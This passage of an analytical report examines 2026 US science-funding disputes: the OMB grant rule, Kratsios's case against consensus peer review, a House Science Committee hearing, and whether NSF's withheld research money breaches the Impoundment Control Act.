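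On June 24, nearly three weeks before the comment period ended, NSF posted changes to its own grant policies that would carry out parts of the rule. Lofgren demanded that NSF withdraw the changes, arguing that the early start showed it had no real interest in what the public thought (Office of Zoe Lofgren, *Ranking Member Lofgren Demands Reversal of Changes Made to NSF Award Policies*, 2026).

On August 2, eleven days after the hearing, Senate appropriators announced a bipartisan deal on a stopgap funding bill that would also block the rule, as reported in Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026). The Senate passed it by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and Trump signed it on September 2, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). Those margins don't measure opposition to the rule, because members were voting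 to keep the government open and the House had earlier passed a stopgap without the block.

Section 157 of the law bars OMB from issuing this rule or a "substantially similar" one through December 11. It is less clear whether the section stops other agencies from adopting the same policies separately. In a November 5 letter to Congress, more than 100 organisations complained that the Education Department and NSF had proposed rules that mirror OMB's, Knott reported. They added that NASA and the departments of Agriculture, Energy, and Housing and Urban Development had tried to adopt parts of OMB's rule.

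NSF has since read thousands of comments and removed from its draft the provisions that "rested solely on OMB's proposal", according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from AIBS, an association of biology organisations. NSF may have kept appointee review, because that is also based on the 2025 order.

In early December the rule was neither final nor withdrawn. None of the pending spending bills would renew the block, according to the advocacy page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*. Unless that changes, OMB could finish the rule from December 12, once it has reviewed and responded to the comments. Opponents have threatened to sue, and Knott expects a legal challenge once the rule is final.

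### Kratsios's case against the present system

Kratsios (2026) argues in *Science: A New Golden Age* that the country spends far more on research than it used to, but breakthroughs have not kept pace. He blames this partly on how agencies choose projects, since panels that work by consensus tend to turn down unusual ideas. He therefore thinks agencies should try other ways of choosing, and give more money to individual scientists and new kinds of research organisation.

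He follows an imaginary young scientist through the system to show what is wrong. She spends two to four months writing a proposal. If she sends it to NIH in February, she probably won't hear the result by the end of the year. If she wins the grant, she faces paperwork that has grown by at least 270 federal requirements since 1991. Older colleagues can hand this work to their postdocs, but her laboratory is too small.

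Scientists who apply for grants learn to be cautious. Reviewers often hold grants in the same field, and Kratsios argues that they enforce the field's existing views. The agency has little reason to correct them, because nobody is penalized for rejecting a breakthrough or for funding "safe work that changes nothing". Between 1980 and 2008, the average age of scientists leading NIH grants rose from 39 to 51.

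Much of this is familiar to scientists and not particularly partisan. In *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?*, a response from the Federation of American Scientists, Robertson and Young (2026) called the report "a serious reimagining" of how science is organised. They agreed that the system's past success is no reason to avoid asking whether it meets today's needs.

Kratsios also argues that because taxpayers fund the research, an elected government should decide which goals matter most, while scientists design and carry out the work. Presidents and Congress have long set priorities this way, as when they decided to go to the moon. The OMB rule goes further by applying the president's priorities to each grant. The case for letting elected officials spend more on fusion doesn't establish that a particular fusion proposal should have to satisfy an appointee.

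### Golden tickets and other new kinds of grant

Kratsios's best-known idea is the "golden ticket", which would let a single reviewer save a proposal whose average score is too low for funding. If one of five reviewers thought the biologist's proposal could change the field and the other four thought it would probably fail, the enthusiastic reviewer could still save it. AIP reported that NSF's technology directorate is already piloting the idea.

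The most original proposals may divide experts, and an average score hides the difference between a proposal that every reviewer finds decent and one that a single reviewer loves. A ticket that lets one reviewer fund a proposal could get the second kind funded, but that reviewer may be wrong or a friend of the applicant. Agencies can limit the damage by giving each reviewer very few tickets and publishing how the projects turn out.

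Long-horizon grants would give scientists more money for longer and require less detail in advance. The model is NIH's Pioneer Award, which pays up to $700,000 a year for five years without requiring a detailed experimental plan, according to The Next Web. Kratsios puts NIH's standard grant at about $250,000 a year. One Pioneer Award can therefore cost nearly as much per year as three standard grants, so if the budget stays the same, making more awards of that size would leave fewer scientists with grants.

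There is some evidence that long-term support works. Kratsios cites research in which scientists given longer support and more room to fail early on produced more hits and more misses, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks.

Fast-track grants would give scientists a quick decision, which is useful when an opportunity is brief. Kratsios also recommends prizes, which pay for results, and "regranting", in which an agency gives money to scientists who pass it on to others. He points to DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, where individual programme managers choose projects and assemble teams without a panel's agreement.

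In each case, the person with more power is usually someone who knows the science, and Kratsios also wants programme officers to have more discretion. This is hard to reconcile with the OMB rule as written. Under the rule, a golden ticket would still be only a recommendation, and an appointee could not routinely defer to it. A scientist with a five-year grant might also hesitate to start a risky five-year experiment if the agency could end the grant whenever it found that to be in its interest. The administration could reduce the conflict by exempting these programmes or using the termination power sparingly.

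Kratsios wants agencies to test his ideas. He recommends that each science agency set up a unit to run controlled experiments on how it awards grants, and NSF announced such an office in October. An agency could, for example, give golden tickets to half its panels and compare the results several years later. His joint memo with OMB gave agencies 90 days to plan new funding methods and other reforms.

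### Has research become less groundbreaking?

There is good evidence that some kinds of progress now take more effort. According to a study that Kratsios cites, doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In agriculture, research effort has grown by a factor of 3 to 25 since 1969, depending on the measure, while crop yields have kept rising at about the same pace.

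These studies measure progress per researcher. Chips kept improving, though improving them became more expensive. That is a problem for whoever funds the research, but it is different from discovery slowing down, and Kratsios sometimes conflates the two.

His figure for medicine also describes only the period up to the late 2000s. He writes that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of industry research has fallen about 80-fold since 1950, halving roughly every nine years. At that rate, it would have fallen 80-fold by about 2007. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel et al., 2020) found that drug companies' productivity had begun to recover after 2010. Its co-authors included Jack Scannell, who had helped to make the original decline famous.

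Kratsios also cites research showing that papers and patents have become less "disruptive". The best-known study of this kind is *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), by Park, Leahey and Funk. They scored a paper as more disruptive when later papers cited it without also citing the older work it built on, which suggests it had replaced that work. The average score fell steeply from 1945 to 2010. But the number of highly disruptive papers stayed fairly steady, so the decline partly reflects a growing number of ordinary papers.

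Even the fall in the average score is disputed. Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that it came largely from a flaw in the data. Papers with no recorded references automatically get the highest possible score, and they are more common among older entries. Park and his colleagues replied that the decline remains when they account for this. Basing much policy on this measure would be unwise until the dispute is settled.

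None of these studies directly tests Kratsios's claim to the committee that the grants themselves had become less ambitious. Testing it would require comparing proposals from different decades, including those that agencies rejected.

There is good evidence that progress has become more expensive in several fields, but it is much less certain that breakthroughs have become rarer.

### Is peer review the cause?

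Kratsios's own examples suggest that peer review isn't the main reason progress has become more expensive. Companies do most of the research on chips and pay for most drug development, and they don't choose their projects through NSF or NIH panels. If progress became more expensive in those fields too, the simplest explanation is that people tend to solve the easier problems first.

Kratsios anticipates this and replies that scientists have often thought a field was nearly finished just before it took off. He recalls that a professor told Max Planck that physics was almost complete. The story is a good reason not to give up on a field, but it doesn't show that the remaining problems are as cheap to solve as the earlier ones. Planck's breakthrough also isn't evidence for or against grant panels.

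The evidence that panels dislike novelty is better. In an experiment at a medical school, Boudreau and colleagues (2016) had 142 experts evaluate 15 research proposals, and the more novel proposals tended to get lower scores. Kratsios also cites a study which found that after star biomedical scientists died unexpectedly, outsiders moved into their fields and often produced highly cited work. This suggests that the stars and their circles had been keeping others out. He describes their dominance as informal, though, so changing how panels vote might not have helped the outsiders much.

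However, panels seem able to recognise good work. Li and Agha examined more than 130,000 NIH grants in *Big names or big ideas* (2015) and found that projects with better review scores produced more papers, citations and patents. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) looked only at the grants with the best scores and found that the scores poorly predicted which would be most productive. Both findings can be right, because reviewers may be able to tell strong proposals from weak ones and still be close to guessing among the strong ones, where most of the hard decisions fall.

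Both studies cover only projects that NIH funded, so they can't show how many potential breakthroughs the panels rejected.

Peer review plausibly makes science somewhat more cautious, but there is little reason to think it caused a general slowdown. That possibility is enough to justify golden tickets for a small share of the budget, especially if agencies study the results. The OMB rule is not justified, because Kratsios's argument includes no evidence that political appointees are better than scientists at spotting unusual ideas that will work.

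### Does merit review lean to the left?

The other argument for the rule is political. Babin had asked Kratsios how the changes would restore accountability. OMB addresses a similar question in the rule's preamble, where it claims that grants had come to promote a "woke" agenda. Its main evidence about NSF is a 2024 Senate Commerce Committee report, which found that 27% of NSF's new grants that year supported diversity initiatives or "far-left perspectives", up from 0.29% in 2021. Kratsios appears to use the same figures.

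The rise is striking, but it does not show that liberal reviewers were favouring liberal applicants. The reviewers' politics can hardly have changed that much in three years. But the administration changed in 2021, and with it the priorities that agencies gave applicants. Kratsios himself describes a scientist tempted to "dress up" a good technical proposal with ideological language to get it through review. Counting such proposals as ideological projects would exaggerate the problem.

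If he is right about that scientist, the example is a problem for the rule's supporters, because it suggests that applicants write what they think the people in charge want to read. Requiring awards to advance the president's priorities would give applicants new phrases to add, which would change again with the next president.

### Universities, overhead and connections

April McClain Delaney criticized the proposals on different grounds, telling Kratsios that individual scientists "couldn't do their jobs without the infrastructure available to them on campus", MeriTalk reported. She thought the report ignored universities' vital role and tried to change "too much, too quickly" before hearing from everyone involved.

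She was unfair to say that Kratsios ignored universities. He credits them with much of the country's scientific success and considers them well suited to curiosity-driven research and to training scientists. He objects that agencies rely on them for almost everything, including projects that need a permanent team of engineers. Many of his alternatives, such as X-Labs, are also institutions, so "individual scientists over legacy institutions" is a somewhat misleading slogan for them.

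Her point about infrastructure is stronger, because someone has to pay for it. Universities charge federal grants for "indirect costs" such as buildings, utilities and administration. Kratsios says major institutions negotiate rates of 50% to 60% of direct research costs, although the effective rate is often closer to 40%.

If the biologist's $500,000 includes overhead at 40%, about $357,000 goes to the research and $143,000 to the university. At 15%, the research would get about $435,000, or $78,000 more, which could pay much of the cost of a postdoc. But the laboratory would still need electricity, safety inspections and a roof, and the university would have to find the $78,000 elsewhere or provide less.

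Kratsios notes that universities often accept overhead rates of 10% to 15% from private funders, and takes this as a sign that the federal rates are too high. He may be right, but universities might also be covering the shortfall on private grants from other income, which they couldn't do if every funder paid so little. He acknowledges that some overhead pays for legitimate infrastructure but doesn't estimate how much is waste, and without an estimate it is hard to know the right rate.

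The administration seems to have softened its approach to overhead rates. The OMB proposal ends an effort to cap them, according to Times Higher Education's *White House aims to establish political oversight of federal grants* (2026). Instead, a low rate would work as a tiebreaker between otherwise equal proposals. This would still put pressure on universities to charge less, and could favour those with other sources of money to maintain their laboratories.

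McClain Delaney also worried that grants could depend on an applicant's connections to the administration. That risk isn't limited to political appointees. Giving one person more discretion makes it easier to fund a friend as well as a brilliant outsider. A panel is slow and cautious partly because several people have to agree, which also makes favouritism harder. DARPA's managers and reviewers with a golden ticket at least have relevant expertise and can be judged on the results of what they fund. An appointee who rejects the biologist's proposal because it doesn't serve the national interest may never be judged that way, since the experiment won't take place.

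Kratsios told the committee that NSF's awards would continue to be merit-based, Scientific American reported. But under the proposed rule, the appointee's check is "part of the merit review process". NSF could therefore reject the highest-rated proposal in biology for failing to advance the president's priorities and still describe the decision as merit-based.

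## Where did Republicans and Democrats stand?

Republicans on the committee mostly backed Kratsios's plans, while Democrats accused the administration of wrecking the research system those plans depend on. Both parties wanted to stay ahead of China and supported research on quantum technology and fusion. In the published accounts, no Democrat objected to the Genesis Mission's basic aim of speeding up science with AI.

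### The Republican case

Babin wanted the committee to judge a science budget by its results. In his opening statement, he called funding levels, overhead costs and grant rules "important discussions", but said that "funding alone is not a measurement of success". He said the president's request put money into AI, quantum, advanced manufacturing, nuclear and biotechnology, fields he thought would decide the next century.

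His main reason for urgency was China. He said the Chinese Communist Party had made AI a national priority "and is spending accordingly", and that Chinese models trailed American ones by only a few points on leading benchmarks. He also accused Beijing of targeting American universities and national laboratories to obtain their research. He cited Stanford's AI Index, which put private investment in US AI companies at nearly $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's.

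These figures don't fit well with his argument about results. Babin measured America's lead partly by what investors spent and China's threat partly by what its government spent, so he evidently considers spending informative. Private investment is also a poor substitute for NSF funding, since few investors would fund a biologist's research with no product in sight.

His description of the request is also inaccurate for NSF, where Trump proposed cutting both AI and quantum science. It is more accurate for DOE and NIST, where the administration wanted more money for Genesis and for evaluating AI models.

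Babin had sounded more guarded in a June 2025 statement on biotechnology, in which he acknowledged researchers' concerns about that year's budget request and called the request "an opening proposal, not a final verdict". In July 2026 he told the committee that competition with China was "exactly why this budget matters".

Other Republicans praised specific results. Mike Haridopolos called it "a great year for science" because of the funding for NASA and its Artemis moon missions, FedScoop reported. He also said he had liked the idea of DOGE because it had uncovered so much wasteful spending. Matt Van Epps credited Trump's nuclear policy with getting four test reactors to sustain a chain reaction before July 4, one more than the goal.

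Rich McCormick asked how OSTP was strengthening the biotechnology workforce. Kratsios replied that he wanted agencies to prioritize biotechnology in their grants, according to Kuo. That may be hard at NSF if Congress accepts the deep cut to biology that Trump requested, although the biology directorate also funds work with little connection to biotechnology, such as ecology.

### Did any Republican voice doubts?

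None of the accounts mentions a Republican criticising the NSF cuts or the slow grants. Jay Obernolte came closest when he asked about money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In reply, Kratsios also mentioned how hard it is to recruit AI experts into government, GovCIO Media reported. The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned that week after three months in the job, according to AIP.

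Republicans also joined Democrats in asking how data centres affect water and electricity prices. These questions were awkward for an administration that wants more computing power for AI, even if the members asking supported its goals.

Republicans expressed stronger doubts through their spending bills. Appropriators in the Republican-controlled House proposed far more for NSF than Trump wanted and nothing for DOE's new Genesis office. So a Republican could praise Kratsios's plans at the hearing without intending to vote for the budget behind them.

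### The Democratic case

Lofgren suggested adding "in the People's Republic of China" to the hearing's title, "Unleashing the Golden Age of Science". In her view, the administration was helping China by damaging American research while China spent more and recruited scientists from the US.

"Big new initiatives and promises mean nothing when agencies act capriciously," Lofgren said in her prepared statement. She complained that agencies were cancelling grants midway, delaying awards that had passed merit review and blacklisting universities. Her argument applies even if Genesis is a good programme, because a university that can't rely on an agency to keep paying will hesitate to hire people for any project, new or old.

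She also accused Kratsios of running government research like a venture capital fund. She said she appreciated what venture capital had done for Silicon Valley, but that Silicon Valley would not exist without government-funded basic research. The accusation was only partly fair, since Kratsios also recommends long-term grants for individual scientists.

Lofgren also criticized the government's practice of taking shares in companies. She said the administration was "acting like a bunch of communists" by bullying firms into handing over equity in return for federal funding. She wanted to know how and when it would sell the shares and where the profits would go.

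Such deals are reasonable in principle because a share lets taxpayers profit if a company succeeds, which a grant usually doesn't. But the government has to choose companies fairly and the public has to get the proceeds, and nobody can check either if the terms are secret. Lofgren suspected that the president's friends would benefit. In July, she and three Democratic senators opened an investigation into the investment firm Cantor Fitzgerald and the mining company USA Rare Earth after a $1.6 billion deal with the administration, according to the House Science Committee Democrats. The accounts of the hearing include no reply from Kratsios about the shares.

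### Did PhD admissions fall by 15%?

Lofgren's 15% figure is correct for the 55 AAU universities it covers, according to Miller and Smith's *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*.

The data measure offers of admission, not how many students enrolled, as Katy Smith explains in *U of A grows doctoral admissions, talent* (2026). Lofgren also overgeneralized when she applied the data to "U.S. universities", because AAU's members award only about half of the country's research doctorates, and not all members took part.

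Lofgren said the decline was 17% for offers to foreign students and 13% for offers to Americans. Katy Smith gives the same percentages for AAU's public universities alone. Private universities may have cut offers by similar amounts, or Lofgren's figures may leave them out.

The figures for public universities make her point about American students stronger than she did:

| Applicants to public AAU universities | Change in applications | Change in offers | Approximate change in the chance of an offer |
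|---|---|---|---|
| American | +2% | −13% | −15% |
| Foreign | −20% | −17% | +4% |

Fewer Americans got in than the year before, even though more applied. The last column, roughly calculated from the other two, suggests that an American applicant's chance of getting in fell noticeably, while a foreign applicant's rose slightly.

Marguerite Bowling of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, suggested in The College Fix's *Ph.D. admissions fell 15% over past year as international applications drop* that better job prospects might be drawing students away from doctorates. But that would reduce applications from Americans, and she acknowledged that those rose.

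Chance Layton of the National Association of Scholars, a group critical of universities' politics, told the same outlet that research cuts had contributed but the main cause was the loss of foreign students. That loss can't directly explain why universities turned away more Americans, but it could do so indirectly, because foreign students' fees help pay for other things. The Council of Graduate Schools' *2026 International Flash Survey Brief* (2026) reports that the loss has "significantly affected the bottom line" of American universities.

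Miller and Smith mainly blame uncertain federal funding. A PhD takes five to six years on average, and a university that doesn't know whether its grants will last may be reluctant to promise a student that much support. The University of Arizona's experience fits this explanation. It set up a fund in March 2025 to support laboratories when federal grants were late or interrupted, and it made 1% more PhD offers in 2026, although its foreign applications fell by 26%. But this is one university's account of its own success, and Arizona may have differed from other universities in ways besides the fund.

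Lofgren added that the decreases were "across the board in STEM fields". Miller and Smith don't break their figures down by field. In physics, AIP found that the number of first-year graduate students fell by 270 in autumn 2025, the largest drop since 1994 outside the pandemic. Foreign students accounted for 171 of that drop. This supports her claim about the previous year, at least in physics.

Layton also questioned whether fewer PhDs would be a bad thing, since the labour market had not yet absorbed earlier graduates. That is a fair question, but it can't be answered from the admissions data. If the aim were to train fewer scientists, though, late grants would be a poor way to do it, because they don't direct the cuts towards fields with too many graduates.

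### What each member asked

The table covers the 11 members whose remarks appear in the published accounts. "None reported" means that these accounts include no reply from Kratsios, though he may have given one.

| Member | Party | Subject | Kratsios's answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Babin | Republican | Liberal bias among reviewers; how new grant rules would restore accountability | None reported to him directly | FedScoop |
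| Mike Haridopolos | Republican | Praise for NASA funding and DOGE | None reported | FedScoop |
| Rich McCormick | Republican | Biotechnology workforce; links between industry and universities | Wants grants to prioritise biotechnology | Kuo |
| Jay Obernolte | Republican | Money for the federal centre that evaluates AI models | It could use more | GovCIO Media |
| Matt Van Epps | Republican | Chinese AI models; access to biological data | The US must lead in open models; interested in his data bill | Office of Rep. Van Epps |
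| Zoe Lofgren | Democrat | Missing NSF money; White House influence on grants | Referred her to NSF; denied that the White House picks proposals | House Science Committee Democrats; FedScoop |
| George Whitesides | Democrat | Slow grants; OSTP's role in approvals | Would look into the delays; denied any OSTP role in individual grants | House Science Committee Democrats; FedScoop |
| Suzanne Bonamici | Democrat | White House involvement in NSF reviews | Denied that it helps decide which proposals get funded | COSSA |
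| Deborah Ross | Democrat | Proposed grant rule; researchers leaving the country | None reported to her directly | IANS |
| Bill Foster | Democrat | Who steers AI; merging DOE's advisory committees | None reported | Kuo |
| April McClain Delaney | Democrat | Universities' costs; political influence; late release of the report | Change is needed because discovery has slowed despite more funding | Kuo |

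Kratsios answered Republicans' questions about AI more fully than Democrats' questions about NSF. The difference may partly reflect the topics, since his office works on AI policy and he could refer questions about NSF's accounts to NSF.

### Who steers AI

Bill Foster, a physicist, was concerned that a small, insular group was steering AI and "recursive self-improvement", according to Kuo. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems help build better AI systems, which can then do more of the work on the next ones. If this process speeds up, outsiders have less time to notice and correct mistakes, so it matters more how many people are watching and whether they are independent.

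Foster also objected to DOE merging its Office of Science advisory committees into a single large one. Each separate committee had brought together specialists in its field, while the new one might have only one expert in a subject such as fusion. Even if that expert were excellent, nobody else on the committee could easily tell when they were wrong. A combined committee is better placed to weigh one field against another, though, because specialists tend to favour their own.

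Other Democrats questioned the dismissal of scientific advisory bodies, according to *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026), an agency report carried by ChinaTechNews. Kratsios answered Democrats' criticisms by defending the administration's "gold standard science" policy, which requires federally funded research to be reproducible and transparent. That policy sets standards for research but doesn't replace outside advice on which research to do.

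Van Epps was more worried about Chinese AI. The Chinese company Moonshot had just released a model that competed with leading American ones, and he cited an accusation published that morning that Moonshot had built it through covert "distillation", which means training one model on another's outputs. He asked how the US could protect its technology while keeping innovation open. He also worried that American companies were adopting Chinese open models, which are cheap and customisable but have fewer safeguards.

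Kratsios objected to covert copying on an industrial scale but said American leadership depended on having both open and closed models. He said his office was doing what it could to support open models, according to the Office of Rep. Van Epps. In the exchange Van Epps published, Kratsios named no measure to stop the copying.

### Foreign researchers

Deborah Ross said the US was losing researchers "to China, to Europe, to anybody who can fund their research", according to *US science shift raises concerns for researchers* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS. Kratsios denied that the administration was undermining science. He said the government should focus on scientists themselves and wanted to "back young American scientists", a remark that did not mention scientists from abroad.

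In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ended a policy that let foreign students stay until they finished their degrees and replaced it with a fixed four-year term, which is shorter than the average PhD. In the Council of Graduate Schools' survey, 78% of institutions expected the change to reduce foreign applications, though applications were already falling.

Republicans tended to treat foreign access as a security problem. In the week of the hearing, the House passed its annual defence bill with an amendment to keep certain foreign nationals out of non-public areas of DOE's national laboratories, AIP reported. The bill passed 216 to 212, along party lines. The national laboratories lead 87 of the first 278 Genesis projects, so the amendment could affect some of those teams if it becomes law.

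The same disagreement had come up at a Senate hearing the day before. Robert Atkinson, founder of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, raised concerns about the number of Chinese postdocs in the US. Julia Phillips, the former NSF board member, replied that chronic underspending on NSF was the greater threat to the country, COSSA reported. Both concerns could be valid, since a foreign government can take a laboratory's research and researchers can leave when funding is short.

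### What the parties agreed on

Members of both parties feared that China would overtake the US, particularly in AI and biotechnology, according to COSSA. In response, Republicans wanted more emphasis on research security and strategic technologies, while Democrats thought steady funding for universities was the country's main advantage.

Republicans and Democrats agreed more fully on quantum research. The committee had approved the National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act with support from both parties, Trump had signed an order on quantum technology in June, and Kratsios told members that the administration wanted to fund a "scientifically relevant quantum computer", Scientific American reported. Lofgren had told Kratsios that the parties agreed on both quantum research and fusion.

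The parties also agreed on some AI legislation. In June the committee had approved ten bipartisan AI bills, including Babin's bill to make federal scientific data ready for AI, which is also one of Genesis's main purposes. Lofgren applauded the bills, though she promised to keep fighting for Democratic priorities.

Lofgren kept to these subjects as the balance of power changed. *Democrats Outline Priorities for Next Congress’ House Science Committee* (Daniel, 2026) reports that she said in October that the administration had "taken a sledgehammer" to the foundations of research and that Democrats would have to put the pieces back together. After the midterms, she told FedScoop that her legislative priorities would be quantum, fusion and AI, although she expected AI to be harder because it had become more political.

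In his written testimony, Kratsios described his recommendations as "bipartisan and nonpartisan". That is roughly true of the technologies he wanted to support, but not of his plans for awarding grants, which divided the committee.

The dispute over Genesis was more about the research cuts the administration was making alongside it than about its aims. Lofgren asked whether NSF's money was paying for the mission, and Kratsios himself told the committee that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. With a growing budget, a Democrat could have supported both Genesis and ordinary grants without asking whether the money for one came from the other.

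That agreement has limits. The accounts don't record Lofgren endorsing Genesis by name. Foster's worry about who controls AI would remain even if Congress paid for the whole mission with new money.

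## What can Congress do if the money is not spent as it directed?

Congress can demand records, write stricter spending laws, or rely on its watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to challenge a delay in court, but all of these take time. Lofgren told the committee that holding back NSF's money was "entirely illegal", but nobody has established that yet. NSF seems to have ignored Congress's instruction on how to divide its research budget, though that instruction probably isn't legally binding. Lofgren has a better argument under a 1974 law on withholding money, but GAO does not appear to have ruled on whether NSF broke it.

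### Is the 5% limit part of the law?

In her prepared statement, Lofgren cited reports that the administration was "taxing" NSF's research directorates by up to 30% to create a "slush fund" for its own priorities. She said this would be "in direct contravention of the funding law that Congress passed in January", but did not name a provision.

She probably meant a direction about how NSF should divide its FY2026 research money. Under the passage quoted in COSSA's *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), "No directorate shall receive more than a 5 percent reduction" from its FY2024 level. COSSA describes this as report language, meaning it comes from the explanatory statement that accompanies the law.

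Section 4 of the act, which Bill Sponsor reproduces, gives that statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as the joint statement that House and Senate negotiators attach to a compromise bill, but those joint statements aren't law either.

The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993). The Indian Health Service had ended a regional programme for disabled children in order to use the money nationwide, although Congress had repeatedly heard about the programme and supported it. The Court unanimously held that judges could not review that choice. When Congress provides a lump sum, its committees' views on how to spend it do not legally bind the agency, but an agency that ignores them may face political consequences.

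NSF receives its research money largely as a lump sum. Congress typically funds the agency through six accounts and leaves programme details to accompanying statements, according to the House Science Committee. For FY2026, the law provided about $7.2 billion for research, and the statement listed how much should go to biology, engineering and the other fields.

Congress wanted NSF to cut no research directorate by more than 5% from its FY2024 level, but NSF's spending plan went well past that limit, according to *IMHO* (Widder, 2026), an essay by a longtime advocate for the agency. The research account was the same size in FY2024 and FY2026, so NSF did not have to shrink any directorate to save money overall. Yet the plan cut the six traditional research directorates by a total of $860 million, or 16%. Social sciences lost 40%, biology 27%, geosciences 22% and engineering 17%.

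The limit had allowed NSF to move some money to new priorities. Cutting all six directorates by 5% would have freed roughly $270 million, almost enough to pay for the $283 million increase that NSF gave its technology directorate. NSF took about three times that much from the six directorates. Widder found that most of the rest went to programmes that span directorates, support for the agency's operations, and polar research. His figures show planned spending, not actual spending.

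Democrats noticed, and in November the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee also flagged that the administration had not complied with earlier limits on cuts to directorates, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

Lofgren had good reason to say that NSF was defying Congress, but the 5% limit alone doesn't make that illegal. Her case would be stronger if NSF had broken a rule in the law itself, such as a requirement to notify the appropriations committees before moving large sums between programmes. Spending laws for these agencies have usually included that requirement. If the FY2026 law does too, her case would depend partly on whether NSF gave notice, which is not publicly known.

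### What a president has to tell Congress

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 instead deals with whether the government spends the money at all. If NSF takes $1 million from biology and promptly awards it to an AI project, it may have ignored the 5% limit, but it hasn't withheld the money. It may be withholding the money if it leaves the $1 million in a central account.

GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* defines an impoundment as any action or inaction by the president or another executive official that delays or withholds money Congress has provided. The law's premise is that the executive branch must obligate what Congress appropriates unless another law allows otherwise. A president who wants to hold money back must send Congress a "special message" giving the amount and the reasons, and can ask for one of two things.

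A *deferral* delays spending. The president can defer money only to prepare for contingencies, to achieve savings from greater efficiency or changed requirements, or because a law specifically allows it. Preferring different research is not a permitted reason. A deferral can't continue past the end of the fiscal year in which the president proposes it.

A *rescission* cancels the money. The president can propose one for any reason, including disagreement with Congress, and can withhold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session. If Congress doesn't pass a bill cancelling the money by then, the president has to release it.

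Neither deferral nor rescission fits what NSF reportedly did. Suppose the White House wanted to save our biologist's $500,000 for an AI competition the following year. It couldn't defer the money for that reason. It could propose a rescission, but if Congress agreed, the money would be canceled and NSF couldn't use it for the competition. To move the money legally, NSF would have to rely on its discretion over the lump sum and then spend the money without undue delay.

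### When does a slow grant become an illegal delay?

Agencies need time to write rules and review applications, so a late grant isn't necessarily an impoundment. GAO looks at why the money stopped and whether the agency is still working towards spending it.

The closest comparison to NSF is NIH. In *Department of Health and Human Services—National Institutes of Health* (2025), GAO examined research grants that NIH had delayed or cancelled and found that the administration had broken the act. GAO estimated that NIH awarded about $8 billion less between February and June 2025 than a year earlier, as it tried to weed out "equity-related" projects, Healthcare Dive reported. GAO cited a 1974 Senate report explaining that the law was meant to keep reserves of unspent money from becoming "a vehicle for furthering Administration policies and priorities" at the expense of Congress's own.

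GAO also ruled against DOE in *Department of Energy—Application of the Impoundment Control Act* (2025), over grants for school buildings that DOE had withheld for policy reasons. It was uncertain whether DOE would resume spending the money.

GAO sided with the Interior Department in a similar case. The department stopped payments under a programme in the 2021 infrastructure law for about a month, then resumed them and said it would distribute the remaining money as directed. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Latest Round of Impoundment Decisions Shows the Importance of the GAO*, GAO found that the pause had not "meaningfully slowed" the programme, which had until November 2026. The law had also given the department wide discretion to assess proposals.

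NSF could argue that its case is more like Interior's, because it is designing new competitions and will spend the money once they are ready. But it had cut its directorates' budgets by June 2026, and the New York Times reported that it was still withholding $1.4 billion when the fiscal year ended, a delay of much more than a month. If NSF was saving the money for the White House's priorities, as Nature reported, its reason also resembles the one GAO rejected in the NIH case. On the public evidence, NSF may well have broken the act, but GAO would need to know who ordered the hold, why, and when NSF expected to spend the money.

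### Why the money did not expire

NSF has until September 30, 2027 to obligate its leftover FY2026 research money. The hearing charter supports this deadline. It describes a request to make the agency's operating account available for two years as well, "to align its period of availability with the program funds".

Having two years to spend the money may help NSF defend itself, since GAO took the time remaining into account in the Interior case. But a policy-driven delay within those two years can still break the act, even if the agency eventually spends every dollar.

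Because of the extra year, the administration could also try to withhold NSF's leftover money in August 2027 until it expires, as it did with foreign aid in 2025. In late August of that year, the White House asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in aid so close to the end of the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days were up. GAO considers this tactic, known as a pocket rescission, illegal, but the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while the case continued.

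### What GAO can do

GAO works for Congress and does not take a position on whether a policy is wise. It can investigate, ask an agency to explain its actions and publish a legal decision, but it cannot order NSF to award a grant.

No GAO decision on NSF's withheld money appears to be public. On October 7, 2026, GAO published *Department of Health and Human Services—Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality*, which also deals with research grants and lump-sum funding, but its findings are about a health research agency, not NSF.

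If an administration refuses to release money, GAO can sue under the Impoundment Control Act after notifying Congress. It did so in 1975 over housing funds and dropped the case after the Ford administration released them. GAO's power to sue matters more since the foreign aid case, in which the Supreme Court indicated that private groups probably can't use the act to force the government to spend. The Court's order was preliminary, but universities would be unwise to rely on their own lawsuits under the act to recover NSF's missing money.

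### The case for executive discretion

The Washington Times (2025) reported that Trump and Vought, his budget director, have said the Impoundment Control Act is illegal and indicated that they want to challenge it in court. During his 2024 campaign, Trump argued that for 200 years, until Congress restricted them, presidents had been able to stop unnecessary spending. If the courts agreed, a president could treat an appropriation as a ceiling and spend less. Congress would then have much less power to insist on research that the president didn't want.

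A more modest argument doesn't require striking down the law. Congress can't predict which scientific ideas will look promising a year later, and an agency with a lump sum can adapt. If NSF's total stays flat and quantum research deserves more, another field has to get less. An elected government also has some claim to set the priorities, as Kratsios argues.

Babin's complaint that Washington had judged success by "dollars obligated" fits this view, because an agency rushing to meet a deadline may fund weak projects. House Republicans also wanted to leave NSF more freedom than the Senate did. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, they did not address Trump's plan to close the social science directorate in their FY2027 spending bill, and they accepted merging the education directorate's budget into the main research account.

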